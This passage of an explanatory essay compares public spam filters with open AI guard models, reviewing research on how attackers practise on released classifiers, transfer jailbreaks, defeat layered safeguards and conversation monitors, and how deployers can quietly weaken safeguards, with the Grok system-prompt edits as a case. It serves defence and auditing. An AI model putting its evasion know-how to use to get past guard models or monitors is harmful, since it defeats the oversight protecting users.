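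Both studies classify about half of the techniques as extinct, but differences in their methods and data weaken this agreement. Pu and Webb didn't publish their method for sorting techniques into groups, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own, which also counts a technique as extinct if it was absent throughout. Some of the 316 may therefore never have appeared in their collection. The two teams also used different versions of SpamAssassin, which shared only about half of their rules, and Irwin and Friedman had less than a tenth as many messages per month. Both studies still show that some but not all techniques disappeared under a public filter.

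### Would the spam have changed anyway?

Developers write rules from the spam they have already seen. Suppose that spammers replace half of their techniques every year for reasons unrelated to any filter, such as new products to sell or new sending software. Rules written from the 2006 spam will then match only about half as much spam in 2007, even if the developers keep the rules secret. Developers also tend to release rules for a technique when it is near its peak, after which it is likely to decline anyway. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that new releases mostly dealt with kinds of spam that had grown to at least 10% of the total.

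The timing of one decline also fits badly with the idea that publication caused it. Pu and Webb found that spammers' use of web formatting to disguise words rose in 2003 and fell slowly from the end of that year, and they attributed the fall to filters. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin first shipped rules against this technique in 2004 and took this as support for that explanation, but the decline had started before that release. Spammers may have been reacting to other filters or to early versions of the rules in the public code, or they may not have been reacting to anything in particular.

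Even where spammers did react to SpamAssassin, they may have been reacting to their mail being blocked, which they would notice even if the rules were secret. None of these studies isolates the effect of publication by comparing a public filter with a secret one built from the same mail and protecting similar users.

For comparison, the closest example of a secret filter is the one used by Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) reports that one way of encoding letters to hide words appeared in 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail in 2003. It was easy to detect, and after Hotmail and others began detecting it, it fell to 0% by 2004. Another disguise, which comes in many variants, rose from 7% to 15% over the same period. Extinction and coexistence therefore both occurred at a service that did not publish its filter.

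Some of Hotmail's new techniques worked well on historical data, but spammers adapted to them within a week of deployment. Mason's rule lasted far longer while public. This suggests that the size of the target can matter more than whether the rules are public. It is not evidence that openness slows spammers down, because Hotmail was a much bigger target and Mason had picked a durable rule.

It is also unclear how fast spam changes when spammers are not reacting to filters. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks older, which suggests that spam changes quickly. But Sullivan's 2004 analysis of 2,500 spam messages, as summarised by Calais Guerra and colleagues, concluded that spam evolves slowly.

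Publishing SpamAssassin's rules evidently didn't ruin the filter. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found no substantial change in the filter's effectiveness over two years in which both it and the spam evolved. However, the filter might have improved over that period if its rules had been secret.

### How many test messages an attacker needs

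Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned the attacker's trial and error into a mathematical problem. Write c(x) = 1 if the filter blocks message x and c(x) = 0 if it lets x pass. The spammer has an ideal message, xᵃ, which sells the product best, and every departure from it has a cost:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ · |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵢ describes one feature of the message, such as whether a certain word appears, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature. Removing the product's name would cost more than removing most other words. The spammer can't do better than the minimal adversarial cost, which is the lowest a(x) among all messages with c(x) = 0. In the refund email above, replacing the greeting is enough, so if every change costs 1, the minimal cost is 1.

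The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit others to see whether they are blocked. Lowd and Meek asked whether the attacker can always find a passing message whose disadvantage to the attacker is within a fixed multiple of the minimum, using a polynomial number of queries, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

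They proved that the answer is yes for several cases of linear filters, which add up weights and compare the sum with a threshold, as SpamAssassin does with its rule scores. If each feature is either present or absent and all changes count equally, the attacker is guaranteed to find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. In the same setting, though, determining whether a given feature ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. An attacker can therefore get past such a filter with relatively few changes without working out its rules.

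Lowd and Meek then trained two filters of different types on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled, and simulated attackers who knew only a list of ordinary words. With a list of the 1,000 most common words, attacks took a median of about 25,000 queries and 34 word changes against one filter, and about 10,000 queries and 12 word changes against the other. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a word that affected the verdict, which made up 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second. However, Lowd and Meek had designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they expected a spammer with some knowledge of the field to need far fewer queries.

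An attacker with a private copy of a filter does not need to query the live service. A copy would have saved spammers little work at Hotmail, where, according to Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, they could easily get accounts and send test messages until they understood how to beat the filter. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learned about a filter would still help after its owner retrained it.

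### What attackers could not read from the rules

Large spammers tested their messages on private copies of SpamAssassin. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, describes 16 servers that the researchers gained access to in August 2010. The servers belonged to Cutwail, a network of hijacked computers that at its peak sent an estimated 46.5% of all spam. Each Cutwail command server ran a copy of SpamAssassin. Cutwail's software automatically ran every new message template through the filter, and the customer could adjust the template until it went undetected. Anyone who rented Cutwail got this test with it, which weakens the argument that most spammers lack the skill to react to public rules.

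Rewording a message could lower its score, but it couldn't take the sending computer's address off a blocklist. About 13% of Cutwail's machines were on at least one public blocklist an hour after coming online, 46% after three hours and 90% after about 18 hours. The machines looked themselves up on these lists, so their controllers knew which ones had been listed. SpamAssassin's rules for using blocklists are also public. In the current score file, a match on one of them adds 3.335 points, which would bring the reworded refund email from 3.199 back up to 6.534.

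Mail servers accepted only about 30% of the messages that Cutwail tried to deliver. Invalid addresses caused more than half of the failures and blocklisting caused 17%, so filters explain only a limited part of the low acceptance rate. A message that a server accepted also did not necessarily reach the inbox.

Filters also benefited from fresh data. More than 100,000 Hotmail volunteers a day labelled a message they had received as spam or good mail, and Microsoft could train a new filter on over a million messages in about an hour. Iedemska, Stringhini and colleagues translated the manual that came with the Cutwail botnet in *The Tricks of the Trade*. It advised spammers to keep campaigns short so that filters had less time to catch up. Much of the manual's mathematics was wrong, so this advice is better evidence that the operators worried about filter updates than that short campaigns worked.

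The third addition was training on each user's own mail. Cormack and Lynam's *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* tested six open-source filters on 49,086 messages one person received over eight months, correcting the filters along the way. It found that such filters could remove 98% of the spam while losing 0.1% of the legitimate mail. Anyone could read the code, but the word statistics came from one person's mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews attempts to fool such filters by adding innocent words to spam. Random or common words didn't work in one test, and an attacker can't easily guess which rarer words a given person uses.

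SpamAssassin's learning component can add 3.5 points when it is almost certain that a message is spam, or subtract 1.9 when it is almost certain that it isn't. The sender of the refund email can look up both numbers but can't know which one a given recipient's filter will apply. But attackers can also feed a learning filter bad examples. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made one such filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

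### How far the comparison with guard models holds

Spam is profitable only in bulk, and the Cutwail records list more than 1.7 trillion attempted deliveries. The defences that worked without secret rules, such as blocklists and user reports, depended on seeing a lot of mail from the same source. Frequent attempts make secrecy less valuable in Swire's model, but they also give a defender more to learn from. A forum that uses a guard model against floods of scam advertisements is in much the same position as an email provider. But someone who wants a chatbot to answer one forbidden question may send only a few messages, too few for the service to learn much from.

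The harm from a miss differs even more. For someone who gets 100 spam messages a day, a filter that removes 98% of them leaves two, which take a few seconds to delete. If a guard model screens 100 requests for help with a biological weapon, two misses could be a disaster. SpamAssassin's developers could accept many misses to protect legitimate mail, so a public filter's remaining useful by their standard should give little reassurance to a deployer who can't tolerate any misses. Their standard is about right for filtering rude language in a game's chat.

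Skill varies among both spammers and people who try to get past guard models. Many people who send forbidden content to an app probably don't try to disguise it, like the people who kept forwarding the letter from Jody's husband, and a guard model should keep catching them after its release. But spammers were slow to adapt to SpamAssassin partly because they relied on sending software that they couldn't change. A beginner may be able to get past a guard model just by copying a wording that someone else has posted, which takes seconds.

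A policy prompt can be updated as quickly as spam rules. SpamAssassin's developers have delivered rules separately from the program since version 3.3.0 (Linux Pro Magazine, *SpamAssassin 3.3.0 Splits Off Rules*), so an administrator can install new rules without upgrading anything else. New weights for a guard model take longer. Hotmail could retrain its filter in an hour because it ran the filter itself and users reported the spam it missed. The publisher of an open guard model sees none of the traffic, so it would have to get examples of misses from deployers, who may not collect them or may not be free to share their users' messages.

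## What attackers learn from released classifiers and policies

Attackers can practise on a public guard model. Besides its weights, they may also see a live service's verdicts, its scores, the text of its policy or the data used to build its guard model, and each helps them in a different way.

### Five kinds of access

Anyone who uses a product can see what it blocks. One verdict reveals little, because a blocked message may have scored 0.51 or 0.99, but many verdicts together reveal more. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), Yao, Xia and colleagues used the answers of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 to train imitations of their safeguards, with a rule-matching rate above 0.92 for less than $85 in fees. Getting past a strong classifier can take far more effort. The automated search in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) needed about 660,000 queries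 against one of the strongest published classifiers, and raised so many flags that many real services would have banned the accounts. An attacker who has only verdicts can't test attacks in private until they have built an imitation.

Scores make the search easier. If a change to a message lowers its score from 0.93 to 0.81, the service still blocks the message, but the attacker knows the change helped. The deployer still receives every attempt.

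An attacker who has a classifier's weights can run it privately as often as they like and calculate which parts of a message affect the score most. They can also retrain their copy to imitate a deployer's changes. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody can centrally monitor open-weight models.

An attacker can learn which content a policy leaves out and which exceptions it makes just by reading it, without any model. Reading it doesn't show where the guard model will misapply the rules. An attacker who also has the model's weights can practice on almost the same safeguard that a homework app runs.

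Training data shows how many examples of each kind of content the developer collected. An attacker can also use it to train a stand-in for a model whose weights are secret. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider attacks prepared on stand-ins to be the most realistic threat to image classifiers, because the attacker contacts the real system only to deliver the finished attack.

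### Why private practice matters so much

Suppose one in 1,000 variations of a message gets past a guard model, and a service closes an account after 20 blocked messages. An attacker with one account and no copy of the model has about a 2% chance of getting a message through. With a copy, the attacker can test 5,000 variations overnight and has a better than 99% chance of finding one that gets past the copy. If only a tenth of the variations that get past the copy also work on the live service, the first message the attacker sends has about a 10% chance of getting through.

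The real carry-over rate can be higher. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) prepared attacks on safeguards they ran themselves, then tried them on safeguards built on a different model. The attacks succeeded on 33% of harmful requests, using up to 40 wordings of each, and took 15 hours of computing on one high-end processor to prepare. But the researchers chose the most promising attacks by testing them on the target's individual components, so an attacker without that access might do worse.

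Keeping one part of the safeguard secret lowers the carry-over rate but doesn't stop attackers from practicing. An attacker who doesn't know the policy, for example, can practice against ten likely ones.

### Policy gaps and classifier gaps

Suppose a gaming forum bans posts that share "software or codes that give a player an unfair advantage". One user offers to log into other people's accounts and win ranked matches for them. The forum's owners would call this cheating, but the offer involves no software or codes, so a guard model that applies the rule correctly lets it through. This is a policy gap, in which the policy's wording doesn't cover the harmful content.

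Another user shares a program that aims for the player and describes it as a helper for shaky hands. The rule covers the program, but the guard model mistakes the post for accessibility advice and allows it. This kind of error is a classifier gap. To tell it apart from a gap in the rule, the forum can show the rule and the post to a careful human reader. If the reader thinks the rule allows the post, the rule needs work. Otherwise, the model made a mistake.

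Public review can repair gaps in a policy. Once a player points out the omission, the forum can add "or play on someone else's behalf for money". It should then run the old and new rules on a few hundred past posts, to check that the new rule doesn't also block advertisements for coaching. Review helps less with classifier gaps, which usually require retraining.

Both gaps can be large. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) found that Llama Guard 2 recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic comments in a collection of rude and offensive posts, because its categories don't cover ordinary rudeness. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models and services on examples generated from more than 150 real policies. Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of the violating cybersecurity items but only 3.8% of those based on the EU AI Act. A policy gap probably explains part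 of this difference, since Meta did not write its categories to match that law. But Llama Guard 2, which has a shorter category list, caught 53.4% of the AI Act items, so the newer model probably has a classifier gap as well.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) shows that all five open guard models in its main test could be defeated. Hiding the exact safety question gave no protection, because attackers who had to guess it did as well as those who knew it. Retraining one of the models, Shieldstral, cut the attack's success rate from 75% to about 1% on forms of the attack held out of training, but an adaptive search with access to the retrained guard beat it on 47 of 50 items.

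The 1% and the 47 out of 50 measure different things. A fixed test uses attacks written in advance that don't change in response to the defence, so it measures how often the guard fails on attacks like those. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that an adaptive attacker can use each response to learn where the defence is weak and revise the next attempt. In Kanwat's study, 34 of the 47 wins used a variation that made up less than 2% of the attacks in the training data. On 26 of the 47, a search that didn't use the original technique also succeeded, so the retraining had left other weaknesses in place.

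*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found a similar difference for two defences that help AI agents ignore instructions hidden in the material they read. The attack success rate was as low as 1% on a fixed benchmark but above 95% under an adaptive search. A deployer who reads only the benchmark result could badly overestimate how well the defence works.

But Kanwat's adaptive attacker could see the retrained guard's scores and had up to 300 tries per item. A deployer who keeps the retrained weights private and reveals only verdicts would make that search much harder. The attacker would have to practise on the public version and hope that the results hold for the private one.

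### Private policies and private weights

A deployer can add unpublished rules to a public policy, much as OpenAI keeps some of its internal policies private. This can close a policy gap without alerting the people exploiting it. It is less useful against classifier gaps. Kanwat's attack on Shieldstral, for example, had a median success rate of 99% across eight versions of the policy. Private rules also make it harder for users to tell why the service blocked them and for outsiders to spot mistakes in the rules, and the deployer's staff have to check the additions against every new version of the public policy.

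Fenaux and colleagues measured the value of a very small secret, which was whether an image classifier had been hardened against attack. For one attack on a standard collection of photographs, the live model's error rates were:

| Attacker practises on | Live model is ordinary | Live model is hardened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary model | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| A hardened model | 34.84% | 36.41% |

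If the defender announces that the model is hardened, the attacker practises on a hardened model and the error rate is 36.41%. If the defender secretly uses the ordinary model 21.5% of the time, the attacker can't reliably practise on the right model, and the error rate falls to 36.07%. Across nine attacks and two image collections, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by about one percentage point at most. A private policy holds much more information than which of two models is in use, so keeping it secret could help more, but these experiments don't measure how much.

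Local retraining changes the model's mistakes as well as its rules. It can require little computing. Kanwat retrained Shieldstral in about 17 minutes on one graphics card. Getting good examples takes more effort, since the classifiers that OpenAI found outperformed gpt-oss-safeguard were trained on tens of thousands of them.

Retraining can also increase false alarms. When Kanwat trained another version of Shieldstral on the correct labels, its miss rate on undisguised content fell from 53% to about 16%, but its false alarm rate rose from 5.9% to between 12.6% and 14.9%. The retraining that had worked well on Shieldstral raised Llama Guard 3's false alarm rate from 2.4% to 22.5% on harmless text that resembled the attack's format.

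A retrained model may still share the weaknesses of the model it was built from. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that attacks prepared on a public chat model worked better on private versions fine-tuned from it than attacks prepared on unrelated models did. To reduce this risk, McKenzie and colleagues recommend training safeguards on private data or starting from a model that isn't public. Few small companies could afford the second option, and it gives up the main benefit of open release.

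### Several different classifiers

A deployer can run two guard models and block a message if either flags it. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂, the chance that both miss the same violating message is:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation between the two models' misses is ρ. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and both models fail on 0.5% of items. If the weaker model shares all of the better model's errors, both fail on 5%. If ρ is 0.3, both fail on about 2.5%. The second model still helps, but five times as many violations get through as the deployer would expect from independent errors. Choosing a more unusual second model may lower the correlation, but that model may also be less accurate.

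*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) offers some evidence that different models have different weaknesses. Attacks that made an image guard flag harmless pictures worked 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the model they were prepared for, and at most 3.7% of the time on others. However, these attacks caused false alarms rather than getting harmful images past the guard. Each was also prepared against a single model, whereas an attacker with copies of both of a deployer's guard models can prepare attacks against both.

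Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) note in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that people who recommend combining safeguards have assumed, without measuring it, that the safeguards fail on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around a chat model that is easy to mislead. Even with no safeguard, two runs of the attack tended to succeed on the same requests, because some requests were easier to get through. No pair of safeguards failed on the same requests measurably more often than that, so the experiment couldn't show whether any two shared a weakness.

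Of the seven safeguards, a guard model provided most of the protection. It cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six made no measurable difference. It let through 19% of a second type of attack. Together, the seven safeguards refused 83% of a set of harmless test prompts, though measuring each one alone had suggested 60%. Each extra model also takes computing time.

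Deployers can make attacks harder by hiding which safeguard blocked a message. When McKenzie and colleagues could see this, they defeated the components one at a time and succeeded on 71% of harmful requests. They advise deployers to make all refusals look alike and to run every check even after one has flagged the message, so that response times don't reveal which check flagged it. Running every check uses extra computing time on messages that the service has already decided to block.

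### Rate limits and account review

Under a limit of 1,000 messages a day per account, the search that took 660,000 queries would last almost two years on one account, but only about a week on 100. A strict limit also inconveniences heavy users, such as a school whose pupils share one account. It does little against attackers who practise privately, since McKenzie and colleagues' prepared attacks needed only 40 messages per request.

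Reviewing many messages together can reveal an attack that no single message would. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a system that groups similar queries from all users and judges each group as a whole. The system cut one automated attack's success rate from 77% to 0% and another's from 80% to 9%. However, attacks they adapted to the system succeeded up to 100% of the time. Once the system blocks a group, it can also refuse harmless users who ask about something similar.

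Review within a conversation can fail even without such adaptation. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that added up signs of harm within each conversation. Of the 6,000 conversations tested, 2,526 ended in a successful attack. The monitor missed nearly nine in ten of the successful attacks and flagged more than one in seven clean conversations, so its alarms were no better than chance. Human reviewers might do better, but they cost money, and the service has to store private messages for them to read.

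Kanwat advises deployers never to act on a guard model's verdict alone, because a prepared attack may look harmless to both the model and the reviewers. For example, an assistant that makes payments could have a fixed spending limit that applies even when the guard model has approved the request.

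## How a deployer can weaken a safeguard without saying so

Unlike an outside attacker, who has to get past a safeguard as the deployer runs it, the deployer can weaken the safeguard itself while most of what it has told its customers stays true. Suppose the homework app's deployer says on its website that the app "uses gpt-oss-safeguard with OpenAI's teen safety policies". The statement identifies a model and a set of rules, but leaves out the miss rate, how many messages the model checks, and what happens after it classifies one.

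### Five kinds of weakening

The app's developer could narrow a definition or add an exception. A rule against challenges that "could cause serious injury" might become a rule against challenges that "have caused serious injury", which would allow every new stunt until it seriously injured someone. The app would still be running OpenAI's model on a policy derived from OpenAI's, and OpenAI invites developers to adapt its policies.

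Dropping a category is a cruder edit. If the roleplay policy keeps interrupting a popular storytelling feature, the company could delete the policy and keep using gpt-oss-safeguard for the other five risk areas. The website's claim would then mislead parents, though the company could reply that it never promised all six. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists this edit as the way to adapt Llama Guard without retraining it.

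A higher threshold leaves even less trace, because the weights, the policy and the category list all stay the same. gpt-oss-safeguard returns a conclusion instead of a score, but a deployer could lower its reasoning effort, which OpenAI says users can set to low, medium or high. Low effort should use less compute and may be less accurate.

The app could also check fewer messages, for example only the first in each conversation. It could still truthfully describe the model, the policy and the threshold, because it would apply them in full to every message it did check. A deployer could also run the check asynchronously and never act on the verdict. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously so that users don't have to wait, but it keeps the ability to intervene afterwards.

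Finally, the app could log every verdict without acting on any of them and still claim to check every message with gpt-oss-safeguard. The announcement of the teen policies lists both real-time filtering and offline analysis of users' content as intended uses, so even a company that only compiles a monthly report from the verdicts is using the policies as OpenAI suggested.

Developers can have good reasons to separate a verdict from an action. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The guard's "unsafe" verdict is only a warning, because an investigator may legitimately need to save a phishing email. A separate check decides whether the agent may act, and it uses neither the verdict nor the detailed rule behind it. Editing a detailed rule may therefore change the verdict, but it won't change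 the agent's permissions. A customer who saw only the edited rule could easily assume that the permissions had changed too.

These edits all leave the chatbot that the guard model protects unchanged, but a deployer can weaken an open chatbot too. Removing the built-in safeguards of some open models takes only minutes, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

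### What a higher threshold does

Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are violations. At its first threshold, the safeguard misses 10% of violations and flags 2% of harmless messages. At a second, higher threshold, it misses 40% and flags 0.2%. These are invented figures, but they show the usual trade-off:

| Per day | First threshold | Second threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
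| Violations missed | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 1,980 | 198 |
| All messages flagged | 2,880 | 798 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 31% | 75% |
| Share of all verdicts that are correct | 97.9% | 99.4% |

Missed violations quadruple, but almost every number a company is likely to track improves. If a reviewer can handle 400 flagged messages a day, the service needs about seven reviewers at the first threshold and two at the second. Complaints from wrongly blocked users fall by about 90%. The company could truthfully announce that its safeguard had become more accurate, but overall accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare. Switching the safeguard off completely would give 99.0% accuracy, which is higher than at the first threshold.

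The extra misses are hard to see from inside the company. The senders won't complain, and the 400 messages make up only 0.4% of the traffic that passes. An employee who read 250 random messages that had passed would expect to find one. (Outsiders have a different problem, because they can sample only by sending test messages of their own.)

The company can reach 400 misses without ever deciding to accept that many. Suppose it moves to the second threshold in five steps over a year, and each step cuts false alarms by 37% and raises misses by 32%. The first step prevents about 730 false alarms a day and lets through 32 more violations, which many teams would consider a good trade. The fifth prevents only about 116 false alarms a day and lets through 97 more violations. A team that judges each step by the percentage fall in false alarms would rate all five equally.

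The company would also catch 600 violations and miss 400 if it kept the first threshold but checked only a random two-thirds of its messages. False alarms would fall only to 1,320, but the computing bill would fall by a third. A company short of reviewers therefore has a reason to raise the threshold, and one short of computing power has a reason to check fewer messages.

### Legitimate adjustments that look the same

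Moving from the first threshold to the second adds 300 misses and removes 1,782 false alarms. The change is worthwhile if a miss does less than about six times as much harm as a false alarm. That is quite plausible for a review site that screens for fake reviews, since deleting an honest customer's review may be almost as bad as publishing a fake one. For the homework app, which would change the same number in the same file, one missed message about a dangerous stunt could matter more than hundreds of blocked homework questions.

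Companies also change their own strictness for good reasons, as OpenAI does when it adjusts its policies after a launch. *FlexGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model with continuous risk scores, treats it as normal for strictness to differ between platforms and change over time. It offers two ways to choose a threshold: start from defaults based on a written rubric, or calibrate on a small set of labelled examples.

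A deployer that follows either method will have a record of why it changed the threshold and what it expected to happen. This record is useful evidence of good faith, but it isn't conclusive, because a team that wants fewer flags can calibrate on examples that include few of the violations it would rather not catch. A careless team may do the same by accident, since its examples are less likely to include violations that the old safeguard missed.

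It is often easier to establish what the company told people than what it intended. If the homework app had published its miss rate and updated the figure from 10% to 40%, parents could have decided for themselves whether to keep using it. The law or a licence may or may not require such an update.

### How well guard models follow an edited policy

Raising a threshold can only reduce the number of flags. The effect of editing a policy is much harder to predict, because the edit may not change the guard model's output, or may change it in ways the editor didn't intend.

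Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested this with images. Their benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, shows a model the same image under different policies. For example, a policy for medical education might allow a picture with nudity that a policy for a family app would block. The benchmark has 2,000 such questions about 265 images, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly under both the policy that allows the image and the one that blocks it:

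| Model | Pairs with both answers correct |
| --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 4.5% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B (best of six earlier guard models) | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, preview version | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B (made by Song and colleagues) | 72.1% |

A model that flipped a coin for each answer would get 25% of the pairs right, and one that ignored the policy would get none. The specialised guard models mostly scored far below 25%, so they must usually have given the same verdict under both policies. If a deployer loosened the image policy for one of these models, the model might keep blocking images the deployer wanted to allow. If the deployer tightened the policy, its customers would read stricter rules, but the model might provide no extra protection.

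The benchmark favours images close to the line between two policies, so it measures how models handle fine distinctions, not obvious violations. Its results also show that training can help a lot. Song and colleagues took a general-purpose model that got only 4.8% of the pairs right and trained it on matched pairs of policies to produce PolicyShiftGuard-7B. On policy definitions it had not seen in training, the new model still got 70.4% of the pairs right, but its accuracy on individual questions was 69.9%, compared with 86.3% on familiar definitions.

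Experiments with text show a similar problem. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took content that violated a policy and deleted only the rules it violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply user-written policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. But when Li and colleagues removed the whole policy, all three models tested defaulted to "safe". A deployer who drops one rule may therefore see little change in what the guard blocks, but dropping every rule may remove almost all protection.

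Li and colleagues also shuffled the rules without changing their wording. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while another guard model's rose from 60.7% to 67.1%. Someone who compared the old and new policies rule by rule would find nothing missing.

Hu and colleagues tested several kinds of edit on Jev-Guard without retraining it. In one, they cut the time an agent may keep data from 90 days to 30 and tried six actions that this made violations. One of the guard's two outputs still labelled all six "compliant". The other correctly switched to "unsafe", but it also labelled six permitted cases of keeping data for 14 days as unsafe. A deployer that relied on the first output would therefore have kept enforcing the old limit after publishing the stricter one.

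Jev-Guard chose the right category for 23 of 24 actions under the original category list and for all 24 after Hu and colleagues added a category. When they deleted a category and specified where its cases should go instead, the guard chose correctly for only 12. Just reversing the order of the categories reduced the score to 18. These figures are rough because they come from only 24 actions, but they give a deployer reason to test the other categories after deleting one.

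Newer models may follow edits better. *AdaGuard* introduces a test set that includes cases where an agent's recorded actions stay the same while a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the policy changes. Half of the 1,000 cases are violations, so guessing would score about 50%. Five earlier models that deployers can run themselves scored between 57% and 67%, and the largest AdaGuard model scored 89.5%. However, AdaGuard's developers built its training data the same way as the test. The largest AdaGuard model scored 76.8% on another team's benchmark, compared with 80.1% for DynaGuard-8B.

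### Rewording without changing the rules

An edit can change verdicts even if it preserves the policy's meaning. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of AI moderators, tested reworded instructions on several general-purpose models. On one set of test questions, the rewording was a clear improvement for Llama 3.1 8B, whose false alarm rate fell from 97% to 49% while its miss rate rose by only one percentage point. It had almost no effect on Qwen2.5 7B, whose false alarm rate went from 21% to 24%.

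The developers got a worse result when they swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the answer options. On one benchmark, Gemma 2 9B's false alarm rate fell from 26% to 4% and its miss rate rose from 6% to 46%. Raising a threshold has much the same trade-off, but this edit left every rule intact. An engineer could make a change like this while tidying up a prompt and not realize that it had weakened the safeguard.

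Majumdar and colleagues found more stability. When they gave two general-purpose models increasingly detailed versions of Bluesky's policy, 95% and 96% of the verdicts on random posts stayed the same throughout. That is reassuring for ordinary users, most of whose posts are plainly harmless under any version. But in a sample of 1,000 posts, these rates mean that 40 to 50 verdicts changed at some point, which is more than the number of unsafe posts in the sample (fewer than thirty).

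Accuracy figures may not reveal such changes. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,115 playlist requests from a music platform, which moderators had labelled under the platform's content rules. Two nearly identical versions of the policy gave average accuracies of 78.90% and 78.97%, but the model made different mistakes under each. A company that switched between them could report almost the same accuracy even though some users' requests got different verdicts. *Policy-as-Prompt* also warns that companies struggle to track prompt changes, which makes audits harder.

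*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a moderation system that decides new cases by comparing them with precedents, and its operators change the rules by relabelling those precedents. A deployer could therefore weaken the safeguard by relabelling a few dozen old cases as acceptable, without changing the published policy.

### The edits to Grok's instructions

Companies rarely reveal how they have edited their safeguards. The best-documented quiet edits to an AI system's instructions involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. These edits changed system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot is given before each conversation, rather than a classifier's policy. But a single employee can change either kind of text, and the change takes effect without retraining.

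In February 2025, several X users noticed that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see it because xAI let users read the prompt. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI removed the line once people pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added it without asking for approval, believing it would help, and that Musk had not been involved. Babuschkin thought the episode showed that the system was working as it should.

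At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. The new text directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that had circumvented its review process for prompts, according to a company statement reproduced by VentureBeat. It did not say who had made the change. It promised to add checks, have a team monitor Grok around the clock, and publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.

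Users caught the February edit by reading the prompt, and they noticed the May edit because Grok's answers were so strange. An edit that makes a guard model more lenient would seldom have such obvious effects. In the threshold example, the only visible sign is 300 more violations a day among 100,000 messages, and many of the people who see them wanted them to get through.

xAI published its system prompts, disclosing more than several competitors did. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their most advanced systems, and that DeepSeek did not disclose the one used in its hosted service.

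The published prompts have not always matched the ones Grok was using. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, and xAI partly blamed a line in the system prompt about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison looked for that line in the history of the published prompts and did not find it. xAI was updating the published prompts by hand at the time, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went into use.

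xAI still listed the collection on its GitHub page in October 2025. There seems to be no public evidence on whether the prompts in it were current in late 2026, or whether they matched the ones Grok was using. Automatic publication would prevent the kind of gap that Willison found, as long as every change went through the system that publishes them. The employee who made the May edit had already bypassed one company procedure, and could perhaps have bypassed that one too.

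## Testing a deployed safeguard from outside

An auditor who sees only a product's answers can still look for undisclosed edits if the original safeguard is public. To test the homework app, which advertises gpt-oss-safeguard with OpenAI's teen policies, the auditor downloads the model and the policies and runs them together on a set of test messages. The auditor then sends the same messages to the app and counts how often the results differ.

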